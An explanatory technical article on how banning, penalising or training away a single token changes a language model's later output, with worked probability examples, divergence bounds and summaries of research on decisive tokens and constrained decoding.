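# How changing the probability of one token affects the rest of what a language model writes

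## How a language model generates text, and three ways an edit spreads

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, the start of a letter or half a line of code, it computes the probability of each possible next piece of text, adds one piece, and repeats. Chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service agents all generate text this way.

Developers often want a model to produce a particular output less often, such as a slur, a patient's name that the model memorised, or an overused phrase that users have grown tired of. They can block the words during generation, or train the model until the words become unlikely. Both are *targeted probability edits*, changes meant to raise or lower the probability of particular tokens or responses without affecting anything else. Avoiding other effects is hard because of how language models generate text.

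### From scores to text

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. The prompt plus everything generated so far is the *prefix*, and the probabilities for the next token depend on all of it.

For a given prefix the model computes one raw score, a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and do not sum to anything in particular. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

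$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here z_i is the logit of token i and T is a setting called temperature. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a toy customer-service agent with four possible next tokens. Looking up the order has a logit of 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking a clarifying question 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the four exponentials add up to about 19.125. Looking up the order accounts for 12.182 of that, so its probability is 0.637. The others have probabilities of 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The denominator includes every token's exponential, so changing one token's logit changes all four probabilities.

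Lowering the temperature sharpens the whole distribution, and raising it flattens the distribution. When the temperature rises from 0.5 to 2, the probability that the toy agent looks up the order falls from 0.869 to 0.453, and the probability of an outright denial rises from 0.001 to 0.079.

A separate step, decoding, then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so an edit that leaves the same token in first place doesn't change the text at that step. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Many systems trim the list first. Top-k sampling, for example, keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero and rescales those that remain. It therefore already bans most of the vocabulary at every step, and a developer's ban on one word adds to that list. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) treats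 temperature, top-k and similar methods as "sampling adapters", which adjust each next-token distribution.

The chosen token joins the prefix and the model computes a new set of logits. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product, which Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, write in essentially this form:

$$P(r_1,\dots,r_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(r_i \mid \text{prompt}, r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

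Suppose a story begins "Billy woke up in a". If the next word is "hotel" with probability 0.5, and "room" follows "hotel" with probability 0.4, then "hotel room" has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The probability of "hotel" is one factor in this product, and "hotel" is also part of the prefix on which every later factor depends.

### Putting a number on the change

Say the developer wants this model to stop using the word "hotel". To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the story has only three possible next words and invent their probabilities. The table compares a ban with a milder penalty that lowers the logit of "hotel" by 1.1.

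| | Original | "hotel" banned | "hotel" penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| hotel | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| tent | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| spaceship | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Total variation from the original | | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| KL divergence, averaged over the edited distribution | | 0.693 | 0.131 |
| KL divergence, averaged over the original distribution | | infinite | 0.144 |

*Total variation* is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. To compute it, add up the absolute differences and halve the sum:

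$$TV(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

The ban lowers the probability that the next word is "hotel" by 0.50, and no other event's probability changes by more. If the total variation is 0.02, no statement about the next word has become more than two percentage points more or less likely to be true.

*KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler) is the average log-ratio between two distributions:

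$$KL(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The order of the two distributions matters because the average runs over the first. If q is the banned column and p is the original, the probability of both surviving words has doubled, so the log-ratio is ln 2 for each and the average is 0.693. In the other order the result is infinite, because the original distribution puts half its weight on a word that the edited one can never produce. A ban creates this infinity by setting the word's logit to minus infinity. Training does not normally do so, because softmax gives every token with a finite logit some probability.

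Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by the square root of half the KL divergence, taken in either order, so a small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation. For the milder penalty, the bound is about 0.256 and the true value is 0.25. The converse is false, since banning a word with a probability of one in a thousand gives a total variation of 0.001 but an infinite KL divergence in one of the two orders.

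Both measures also apply to whole responses. Their values can be much larger there than at a single step, because the story continues differently after "tent" than after "spaceship".

### Renormalisation, changed prefix, shared weights

The table shows one way an edit can spread, called *renormalisation*. Banning "hotel" doubled the probabilities of "tent" and "spaceship", because the probabilities still had to sum to 1. A ban redistributes the lost probability predictably, since the remaining words keep their proportions to one another (three to two here, before and after). Training may not preserve these proportions, because it can also change the other logits.

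Next, suppose the sampler picks "spaceship". Every later step now depends on a *changed prefix*, one with a spaceship in it, and the story turns into science fiction. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) use the hotel and the spaceship in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* to illustrate how one token can separate two topics. They also expect most of the tokens a model is likely to sample to change only the wording. If "motel" had been on the list, the ban might have hardly changed the story.

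A changed prefix alone can change much of the text that follows, even when the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) stay fixed. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) ran a test very close to a one-off ban. They started with answers to 2,000 chat prompts from two small open models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. In each answer, they picked a token at random, set its probability to zero, rescaled the other probabilities, drew a replacement and had the model rewrite the rest.

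In any such rerun, the sampler draws fresh random numbers, so the text would probably differ even without the edit. Chatzi and colleagues dealt with this by writing the sampler in a form that adds a random number to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total. They could then save the random numbers from the first run and reuse them. Reruns with the saved numbers stayed closer to the original answers than reruns with new ones.

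In one of their examples, they changed a sea captain's name from Lyra to Maeve in the opening sentence of a story and kept the same random numbers. The next sentence was identical in both versions, but then the stories diverged. Lyra reaches for treasure and ends up alone, while Maeve wishes for her lost love and gets him back. This is only one example, but the model's weights and the random numbers were the same both times, so the difference came from the name change.

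*Chaos in reason* (2026) supports this with evidence from models' internal states. Pairs of runs typically stay close together until the first differing token and then separate rapidly, though roughly a tenth of the pairs follow some other pattern. In an agent, the effect can also extend beyond the text. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a different token can lead to a different tool call, and the tool's output then becomes part of the next prefix.

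The third way an edit spreads is through *shared weights*. The model uses the same weights for every prefix, so training aimed at one context can shift the logits in others. For example, a model that learned to avoid "hotel" in stories might also answer a question about Portuguese tax law differently. Neither renormalisation nor a changed prefix explains that difference, which requires a change in the weights.

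Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, looked for this kind of damage after narrow edits. They used MEMIT, which rewrites a stored fact by adjusting a small part of the weights, to make the older model GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome and, in a separate edit, koalas in New Zealand. They then gave the original model the first five words of each of 500 random Wikipedia sentences, let it continue for up to 25 tokens, and worked out what the edited model would have written with the same random numbers. The typical edit distance between the two continuations was 10 to 15%, whereas a confined edit would have left nearly all of them unchanged. This was the best result among the techniques they tried. The Louvre edit only partly worked even on its own subject, since 45.4% of the 75 sentences that had originally put the museum in Paris still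 did so afterwards.

The 10 to 15% reflects changed prefixes as well as shared weights, though. A small shift in the weights flips one token, and the model then generates the rest of the text from a different prefix. Ravfogel and colleagues note that slight variations in token choice accumulate quickly. Many reports of side effects have the same ambiguity, because they show that the text changed but not how much of the change came by each route.

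### Scoring a given text, or letting the model write

One way to separate the routes is to keep the prefix the same. In *teacher forcing*, evaluators feed the model a fixed text and record the probability it assigns to each next token of that text, even if the model would have written something else. Models normally learn to predict text this way too. In *free generation*, the model's own output becomes the prefix, as it does in actual use.

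Bachmann and Nagarajan insist on keeping the two apart, and their arithmetic explains why. Take a model that gets one token in a hundred wrong when it has the correct text in front of it. Teacher forcing gives it 99%. Left to write 200 tokens by itself, it has a chance of more than 86% of going wrong somewhere. (This assumes that only one exact wording counts as right, which is harsh for a story and about fair for a phone number.)

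Teacher forcing gives the old and new models the same prefix, so the edit can't affect the comparison by changing the earlier text. If that prefix is unrelated to the edit, any gap between the two models' distributions must come from the weights. This makes teacher forcing a good way to detect effects that spread through shared weights. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, where they compare a model's probabilities right after a question before and after the edit, using KL divergence as the baseline measure.

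Because of the same property, a good teacher-forced score is weak evidence that an edit is harmless. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used five methods to correct facts that Llama-3-8b had got wrong, then scored the edited models with and without teacher forcing. With task instructions in the prompt, all five methods scored lower when the model had to continue from its own output. A fine-tuning method fell from 0.937 to 0.800, and GRACE, which stores its corrections in an added module, fell from 0.412 to 0.036. Some failures came only after the correct answer, so a test that stops at the length of the reference answer misses them. For example, when asked who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model replied "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name.

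Those scores measure whether the correction worked. Yang and colleagues' evidence on harm to unrelated answers is less clear. After 1,000 successive edits, Llama-3-8b's score on unrelated questions, averaged over the five methods, was 0.378 in the usual teacher-forced test and 0.222 in free generation. But the two tests also differed in their prompts, stopping rules and graders, so teacher forcing explains some unknown part of the gap.

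A result from Liu and colleagues is more worrying because it involves no edit. They asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 factual questions from a standard editing benchmark and had another model judge whether its freely generated answers agreed with the reference answers. About a third did. Teacher-forced token accuracy was 40.6% on those questions and 37.6% on the rest. The scores are this close partly because the test supplies the earlier tokens of the reference answer. Once "Massachusetts" is in the prefix, for example, "Institute of Technology" is easy to guess whatever the question was. An edit could therefore make the model get an unrelated fact wrong while barely lowering its score.

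### The kinds of edit

A ban during generation lowers the probability of chosen words or sets it to zero as the model writes. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes these methods as changes to the logits or probabilities at the decoding stage. The weights do not change, so the effects of a ban can spread only through renormalisation and a changed prefix, and lifting the ban restores the original model exactly.

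Training can spread an edit in all three ways. Preference penalties train the model on pairs of responses to make the worse one less likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this by widening the gap in log-probability between the two. Single-token penalties target one token and are meant to leave the rest of the response unchanged. Unlearning trains a model to behave as if it had never seen certain data, such as one person's address or a series of novels.

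## Estimating how far a change to one token will reach

Before changing a token's probability, a developer can estimate much of the effect on the rest of the text. The developer can calculate part of this estimate from next-token probabilities. The rest requires sampling continuations from different tokens and counting how often each kind of text results.

### An edit at one prefix

Suppose the developer bans "hotel" after the words "Billy woke up in a" and nowhere else. Call this prefix s, and let P(s) be the probability that a story begins with it. Stories that begin differently are as probable as before. The probability of a story that begins with s is P(s) times the probability of the next word times the probability of everything after that word, and the ban changes only the probability of the next word.

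Let p be the next-word distribution at s before the ban and q the one after it. The probability of word i changes by |p_i − q_i|, and the stories that continue with that word share this change among themselves. Their conditional probabilities sum to 1, so what they go on to tell makes no difference to the total. Adding over the words and halving gives

$$TV(P,Q) = P(s)\cdot TV\big(p(\cdot\mid s),\,q(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

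where P and Q are the distributions over complete stories.

The ban has a total variation of 0.50 at its own step. If one story in fifty begins with "Billy woke up in a", the total variation over whole stories is 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.01. So the share of stories that end happily, or that mention a spaceship, can change by at most one percentage point, however different hotel stories are from spaceship stories.

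An individual story can still change completely. Half of the stories that reach the prefix would have gone on to a hotel. After the ban they go somewhere else, and from that word on they may have nothing in common with the old version. Someone who compares two outputs side by side may see a different story, while someone who counts over a thousand outputs finds about ten replaced. (Running both models on the same random numbers helps to show which ones.)

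P(s) also depends on whether the user or the model writes the prefix. If a user types "Billy woke up in a" as the prompt, every output starts from s, so P(s) is 1 and the total variation is the full 0.50. An edit that has a negligible effect across all users can therefore have a large effect for a customer whose prompt template always ends in those words.

### Edits at many steps

Most edits apply at more than one prefix. KL divergence is convenient here because it adds up. The probability of a text is a product, so the log-ratio between two models for a whole text is the sum of the log-ratios at its steps. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, give a short proof of the chain rule that follows:

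$$KL(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim Q}\Big[KL\big(q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here x_{<t} is the text before step t. An evaluator can compute the left side by sampling texts from the edited model, adding up the KL divergences at every step of each text, and averaging the sums over texts. The texts have to come from Q, the first of the two distributions. An evaluator who measures the same divergences on the original model's texts gets a different number and can miss problems at prefixes that only the edited model tends to reach.

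The chain rule also shows that a per-token limit guarantees little over a long answer. If the KL divergence is at most 0.001 at every step, then by Pinsker's inequality the total variation at each step is at most about 0.022. Over 500 steps, the KL divergence can reach a total of 0.5, and the inequality then allows a total variation of up to 0.5 between the distributions over whole answers.

Total variation does not add up exactly, but the sum over steps is an upper limit:

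$$TV(P,Q)\le\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P}\Big[TV\big(p(\cdot\mid x_{<t}),\,q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The proof switches from the old model to the new one a step at a time and applies the single-prefix identity at each switch. The limit is useful while the sum is small. Once the sum reaches 1, the limit gives no information, because total variation can't exceed 1.

Small changes at each step add up quickly over a long text. Suppose a token has probability 0.002 at each of 500 steps, and we ban it. The ban changes little at any one step, but the probability that the original model never writes the token in 500 steps is only 0.998^500, or about 0.37. The other 63% of its texts contain the token at least once, so the ban affects all of them.

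For a ban, that 63% is also the exact total variation between the two models' texts. The ban removes every text that contains the token and makes no other text less probable, because renormalisation can only raise the probabilities of the remaining tokens. This equality holds even if the token's probability varies from step to step, so you can estimate a ban's reach by sampling a few hundred outputs from the unedited model and counting how many contain the token.

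Counting the outputs that contain a token matters because the token's average frequency can mislead. A token with probability 0.002 at each of 500 steps appears once per text on average, and banning it affects 63% of texts. A technical term might have the same average because a tenth of the texts use it ten times each, and banning it then affects only 10% of texts.

### The effect on an outcome

Developers usually care about something more specific than whether the text changed, such as whether an assistant still recommends the right product. Let v_i be the probability of that outcome once token i has followed the prefix. The overall chance of the outcome is the average of these values, weighted by the token probabilities. An edit at this prefix changes it by

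$$\Delta=\sum_i (q_i-p_i)\,v_i$$

Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant whether a certain laptop is good for video editing. The reply starts with "Yes", "No" or "Perhaps", and the outcome of interest is whether the assistant ends up recommending the laptop. The developer thinks it says "Yes" too often and cuts that word's probability from 0.60 to 0.20. The table shows three places where the lost 0.40 might go.

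| First word | Chance of a recommendation after it | Original | Others gain in proportion | "Perhaps" gains it all | "No" gains it all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| No | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Perhaps | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Overall chance of a recommendation | | 0.635 | 0.320 | 0.455 | 0.275 |

All three edits have a total variation of 0.40 and lower "Yes" by the same amount. Yet the chance of a recommendation falls by 0.18 if "Perhaps" takes the lost probability and by 0.36 if "No" does. Someone who knows only how much probability the edit removed can't tell these cases apart. Lowering the logit of "Yes" by the right amount, and no other logit, produces the proportional column, but training may produce any of them. (A ban would take "Yes" to zero and leave "No" at 0.75 and "Perhaps" at 0.25, so the chance of a recommendation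 would fall to about 0.16.)

The change in the outcome is at most the total variation times the gap between the highest and lowest v, which here is 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36. If every first word led to a recommendation equally often, the gap would be zero and the edit wouldn't affect the outcome.

The formula takes the v values as fixed. That is right for a one-off edit at this prefix, but a ban that stays on for the rest of the reply can change them, and so can training. With v′_i for the new values, the full change is

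$$\Delta=\sum_i (q_i-p_i)\,v_i+\sum_i q_i\,(v'_i-v_i)$$

Suppose training changes the first word's probabilities to those in the proportional column and also raises the chance of a recommendation after "No" from 0.05 to 0.15. The second sum adds 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06, so the overall chance is 0.38 instead of 0.32. Sampling continuations from the old model would give an estimate of 0.32, missing the 0.06 that comes from the new weights' effect on what follows "No".

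### Compounding errors and recovery

One changed token may lead to another, and so on until the text is far off course. The classic result comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert's recorded actions. Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each of N steps, measured in situations the expert encounters. The probability that its first mistake comes at step t is at most ε, and in the worst case that mistake spoils all N − t + 1 steps from t to the end. Summing over t gives at most εN(N+1)/2 spoiled steps on average. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 0.055 steps for a ten-step task and 5.05 for a hundred-step task.

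In 2010, Ross and Bagnell proved a bound of this kind that grows with the square of N. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes this quadratic growth to the learner's inability to recover from a mistake, and constructs tasks in which no learner trained only on recorded demonstrations can avoid it. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) extends the bound to tasks with no fixed end and also gives an example where the quadratic growth occurs.

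This applies to an edit with the original model as the expert and the edited one as the learner. For the 500-step ban, the bound gives an average of at most about 250 tokens at or after the first change the ban forces. The exact average is about 184. The bound also counts all of those tokens as spoiled, which greatly overstates the effect of a change like replacing "hotel" with "motel".

The version of this worry for language models is called *exposure bias*. Because training uses teacher forcing and normal use doesn't, a model's mistakes could take its text further and further from its training data. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) tested this on models of its time, using human judges and measures of quality, diversity and consistency. The mismatch reduced performance, but only to a limited extent, and the loss didn't grow as the prefix got longer.

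Whether a text recovers depends on how the model continues from a bad prefix. In a GPT-3.5 response that Bigelow and colleagues collected, an arithmetic slip left a farmer with minus 45 goats. The model wrote that nobody can have negative goats, so he must have sold them all, and went on to a wrong answer. Qwen3-4B, a newer model, did better on a competition problem in *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026). One token cut its chance of reaching the right answer from 0.69 to 0.34, and a later one cut it from 0.44 to 0.16. The model then wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic, and the chance rose to 0.80.

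If the model returns to the same idea in other words, the edit changes little besides the wording, which is a problem for a developer who wants the content gone. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes a measure of this called resilience. Researchers remove a sentence from a model's reasoning, let the model continue, and count how many times they have to remove the same content again before it stops reappearing.

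### Measuring where each token leads

The usual way to estimate the values v_i in the outcome formula is resampling, which means fixing the text up to some point, adding a candidate token, having the model finish the text many times and counting the outcomes. For the shop assistant, 100 replies after each of the three first words would be enough. If the true chance of the outcome after "Perhaps" is 0.50, an estimate from 100 replies has a standard error of 0.05. If the probability of "Perhaps" rises by 0.40, that error adds about 0.02 of uncertainty to the predicted change.

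In 2024, Bigelow and colleagues estimated how the choice of token at each position in a response affected the final answer. They had GPT-3.5, now several generations old, answer 30 items from each of seven tasks, always taking the most probable token. At every position, they sampled 30 continuations from each alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten alternatives. They used a second model to extract the final answers and weighted these by the token probabilities to get a distribution over final answers at each position. They then used a statistical test to look for positions where this distribution shifted abruptly.

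In one response, GPT-3.5 had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely one until the model wrote "Mia", for Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967. After that, the model was almost certain to answer wrongly. In a word problem about electricity use, the most likely answer changed from $504 to $3,528, both wrong, when the model opened a bracket after "weekly consumption". A bracket would be easy to leave out of a list of risky tokens.

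Bigelow and colleagues also estimated each response's *survival*, the chance of getting to the end without sampling a token that would redirect it. A token counted if it put the distribution over answers more than 0.6 away, in Euclidean distance, from where the most probable token would have put it. That means moving at least 42 percentage points of probability between answers. (The survival formula printed in the paper would rise along the text. The falling curves that the paper plots fit the standard formula, which multiplies together the chances of getting past each position safely.)

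| Task | Responses with an abrupt shift | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a coin through flips (CoinFlip) | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining the last letters of names (LastLetter) | 63% | 0.30 |
| Multiple-choice maths (AQuA) | 30% | 0.33 |
| School maths problems (GSM8k) | 27% | 0.18 |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 43% | 0.13 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% | 0.26 |
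| Short stories with a choice of two endings (StoryCloze) | 7% | 0.27 |

The two columns had almost no correlation across responses. None of the CoinFlip responses contained an abrupt shift, for example, yet on average they had only a one-in-five chance of surviving. The first column describes the path the model took, while survival depends on where the alternatives would have led. An edit forces the model onto an alternative, so survival is the better guide to its effects. Most redirecting tokens were individually improbable, but the risks accumulated, as they do in the 500-step ban.

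Cost is the main obstacle. Each response took about a million tokens, or about two dollars, and the whole study cost about $500. Bigelow and colleagues found that 10 to 20 continuations per token would have given nearly the same number of abrupt shifts as 30, but with so few, noise can look like a shift. An outcome with a true chance of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.09 at 30 samples, and halving that error takes four times as many samples. A follow-up, *Forking Fast* (2026), tries to use fewer samples by fitting a statistical model in which outcomes tend to stay stable for long stretches and then change sharply. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a cheaper search that uses repeated bisection to find tokens with a large effect on success, though it can miss some if the chance of success goes up and down along the answer. A developer who already knows which prefix the edit will touch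 can skip the search and sample from that prefix.

Outcomes other than the final answer are also worth counting. *Thought Anchors* (2025) resamples whole sentences and also estimates how much each one raises the chance that a particular later sentence appears in roughly the same words. A developer could use the same measure to check whether an edit removes a warning later in the text.

### How many tokens are decisive

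In 2025 and 2026 researchers turned to reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Nearly all of these studies use mathematics, where a program can check the result, so the figures may not apply to stories or advice.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, started from *entropy*, which measures how widely a next-token distribution is spread:

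$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when the next token is certain, 0.69 for a fair coin toss, and 1.03 for the original choice between "hotel", "tent" and "spaceship". Of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, about half had an entropy below 0.01. A fifth were above 0.672, which is slightly less than the entropy of a coin toss. The most uncertain tokens were often words such as "however", "because" and "suppose", which connect one piece of reasoning to the next, while the least uncertain mostly finished a word or expression the model had already begun.

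Wang and colleagues then trained models by reinforcement learning on only the most uncertain fifth of tokens. Compared with training on all tokens, Qwen3-8B did about as well, and Qwen3-32B scored 7.71 points higher on AIME 2024 and 11.04 higher on AIME 2025. Training on only the other four-fifths worked much worse. These results are good evidence about where training is useful, but less direct evidence about how far a change to one token reaches, because they don't show what happens when a single token changes.

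Meng and colleagues swapped tokens between Qwen2.5-32B and versions of it trained with reinforcement learning on checkable problems. On answers written by the trained versions, the old and new next-token distributions were almost identical at more than 83% of positions for one training method, DAPO, and at more than 98% for a more constrained one, SimpleRL. They then let the original model write, but took the next token from a trained version wherever the two distributions differed by more than a set amount. With SimpleRL, swapping about 38 tokens per answer (3.9%) raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to 25%, matching the trained model. When the trained model wrote instead, swapping in 29 tokens from the original model lowered accuracy back to 8%.

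The same model generated everything except the swapped tokens, so changing the prefix alone could triple the accuracy or undo the gain. Most of the swapped-in tokens looked reasonable, and a human reader would often have considered them interchangeable with the originals. DAPO's gains were larger, and it took 280 swaps per answer (7.8%) to reproduce them and 173 (10.1%) to erase them. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps in both directions, so no single token was responsible. But the swaps were made exactly where the two models disagreed most, and banning an arbitrary word would rarely target those places so precisely.

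Meng and colleagues found that fine-tuning the same model to copy given answers shifted its distributions at many more positions than reinforcement learning did, so not all training produces such sparse changes.

In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a large reasoning model choose individual tokens for a small base model at the positions where the two models disagreed most. The models disagreed markedly on about 8% of tokens. Correcting these let the 0.6-billion-parameter base model match, and in some settings beat, a model of the same size that had been trained to reason. In *Finding the Cracks* (2026), replacing tokens that the paper's method had flagged as critical improved accuracy much more than replacing random ones.

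The shares in these studies range from about 1.5% of tokens, the lowest figure in Meng and colleagues' swaps, to Wang and colleagues' 20%, but they measure different things. Wang and colleagues chose 20% as a cut-off after finding that 10% and 50% worked less well in training. The other figures depend on how much two particular models differ. None of them is the probability that editing a random token would change an answer.

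Studies also differ on where the decisive tokens are. Shen and colleagues found that disagreement peaked about 5% of the way into a response and was close to its background level by 20%. Meng and colleagues also found the largest average differences near the start, with a smaller rise at the end and a lot of variation between answers. But in GPT-3.5's responses on AQuA and MMLU, many of the abrupt shifts came close to the end, in some cases when the model first stated its answer. So a developer can't assume that late edits are safe.

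Entropy is the most sharply disputed measure. It takes little compute, and some unlearning methods also use it to weight tokens, but it describes only the spread of the token probabilities, while the outcome formula also needs the differences between the v values. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model that splits its probability between "company" and "company's". Entropy is high, but the meaning is nearly the same either way, so the paper recommends substituting the tokens and sampling continuations before calling such a position a fork. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most planning tokens have high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens have a planning function. Shen and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Planning words made up 1.9% of all tokens and 15.8% of the most uncertain 1%,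 so they were much more common there but still a small minority.

Papers also disagree about how much connecting words matter. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) cites evidence that words like "so" and "since" contribute less to the result than equations and key names, whereas Wang and colleagues count "since" among the forks. These claims can both be right, because the first concerns which words can be cut from finished reasoning and the second concerns what the model might have written instead. Cutting "since" from a finished argument may do no harm, even if "unless" in the same place would have led to a different argument.

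Ko and colleagues measured the chance of a correct answer directly instead of relying on entropy. For 1,610 answers by seven small models, they sampled 64 continuations from every position they evaluated, which took 4,047 hours of GPU time. They counted a token as a *cliff* if the estimated chance of a correct answer fell by more than 0.1 plus a margin for noise, and found 709 cliffs in 358 of the answers. In a fresh set of samples, Llama-3.1-8B answered school maths problems correctly 60% of the time when it restarted just before the first cliff of a failed attempt, and 23% of the time when it restarted just after. The number of cliffs depends heavily on the threshold, falling to 202 if the 0.1 is raised to 0.2.

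Some of the 709 cliffs can't be genuine. Ko and colleagues classified about 29% of them as tokens that the model had a more than 99% chance of writing. The chance of success before a token is the average of the chances after each possible next token, weighted by how likely each token is. Writing a token with 99% of the weight can therefore lower the chance of success by at most one percentage point, and the test required a drop of at least 18. These cliffs must come from sampling noise or from some side effect of restarting the model mid-text. A rough calculation supports sampling noise. Where the true chance stays at 0.5, the test falsely detects a cliff at about three in a thousand positions, and there were a great many positions.

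This also weakens the evidence that answers recover after a cliff. Of the 358 answers with a cliff, 32.4% still ended correctly, but some of those had no real drop to recover from, and others still had a fair chance of success after the drop.

Forcing a model to write a near-certain token changes almost nothing, since it would almost certainly have written that token anyway, but banning the token moves more than 99% of the probability at that step to tokens that were very unlikely. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses a test that can detect when such a ban would matter. It takes an answer that the model got right, replaces one token at a time with the next most probable alternatives, and lets the model finish. A token is critical if every reasonable alternative leads to a wrong answer. Banning it at that step would make the answer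 wrong, even if the entropy there was close to zero.

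## Blocking words and phrases while the model is generating

The simplest way to make a token rarer is to subtract a fixed amount b from its logit at every step, which many model providers offer as a setting called *logit bias*. The subtraction multiplies the token's odds, p/(1 − p), by e^(−b). With b = 3, a probability of 0.50 falls to 0.05 and one of 0.02 falls to 0.001, but one of 0.99 falls only to 0.83. A moderate penalty therefore tends to leave a word in place where almost nothing else fits, such as in the middle of a quotation. *Masking*, or banning the token outright, removes it everywhere, including in quotations.

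### Words made of several tokens

Both methods act on single tokens, but many words and all phrases consist of several. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a model might split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning "cat" also blocks every other word that starts with that token. The developer could instead mask "atonic" whenever it would follow "cat", but the model has already written "cat" by then and has to make some other word out of it.

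To compare the options, suppose the next word starts with "cat" with probability 0.10, and "atonic" follows "cat" one time in five. (These numbers are invented.)

| | "catatonic" | Other words starting with "cat" | All other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Mask "cat" | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Mask "atonic" after "cat" | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| If "catatonic" appears, delete it and pick a different first token | 0 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
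| Remove "catatonic" and rescale all other words equally | 0 | 0.082 | 0.918 |

Masking "cat" removes five times as much probability as the developer intended. Masking "atonic" removes the right amount but moves all of it to words that share a first token with "catatonic", so a sentence about a patient in a stupor may end up containing "catalogue". Deleting the word and going back, called *backtracking*, gives results very close to those in the last row.

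A model that has to continue from a bad prefix can also produce nonsense. In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an older open model, to summarise the history of artificial intelligence without the letter A, and masked every token that would have added one. The model wrote about "computionl modeles" and used Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. The mask worked as specified, but the model kept starting words it couldn't finish.

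### Why masking changes more than it removes

Developers also use masking to enforce formats. If a program expects a function call in JSON, a common data format, a parser can track the text as the model writes it and determine which tokens could validly come next. The decoder then masks all the others. Commercial services, including OpenAI's, use this technique widely.

At each step, the permitted tokens keep their relative probabilities, but whole texts don't. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model that writes three binary digits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, under the rule that the string must contain exactly one 1. The permitted strings are 001, 010 and 100. They are equally likely without the rule, so each should have probability 1/3 under it.

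Masking does nothing at the first digit, because a string that starts with either 0 or 1 can still satisfy the rule. Half of the outputs therefore start with 1, and masking forces all of these to become 100. The other half splits evenly between 001 and 010, so 100 has a probability of 1/2 and the other two strings have 1/4 each.

In general, let Z_t be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t. Masking divides by Z_t at every step, so a permitted text x has probability

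$$Q(x)=\frac{P(x)}{\prod_t Z_t}$$

where P(x) is its original probability. If we instead discarded every forbidden text and rescaled the rest, we would divide every permitted text by the same number, P(C), which is the probability that the unedited model writes a permitted text. Masking divides different texts by different numbers and favours those that pass through steps where the rule permitted very little. For 100 the product of the Z_t is 1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, while for the other two strings it is 1/2, so 100 becomes twice as likely as either.

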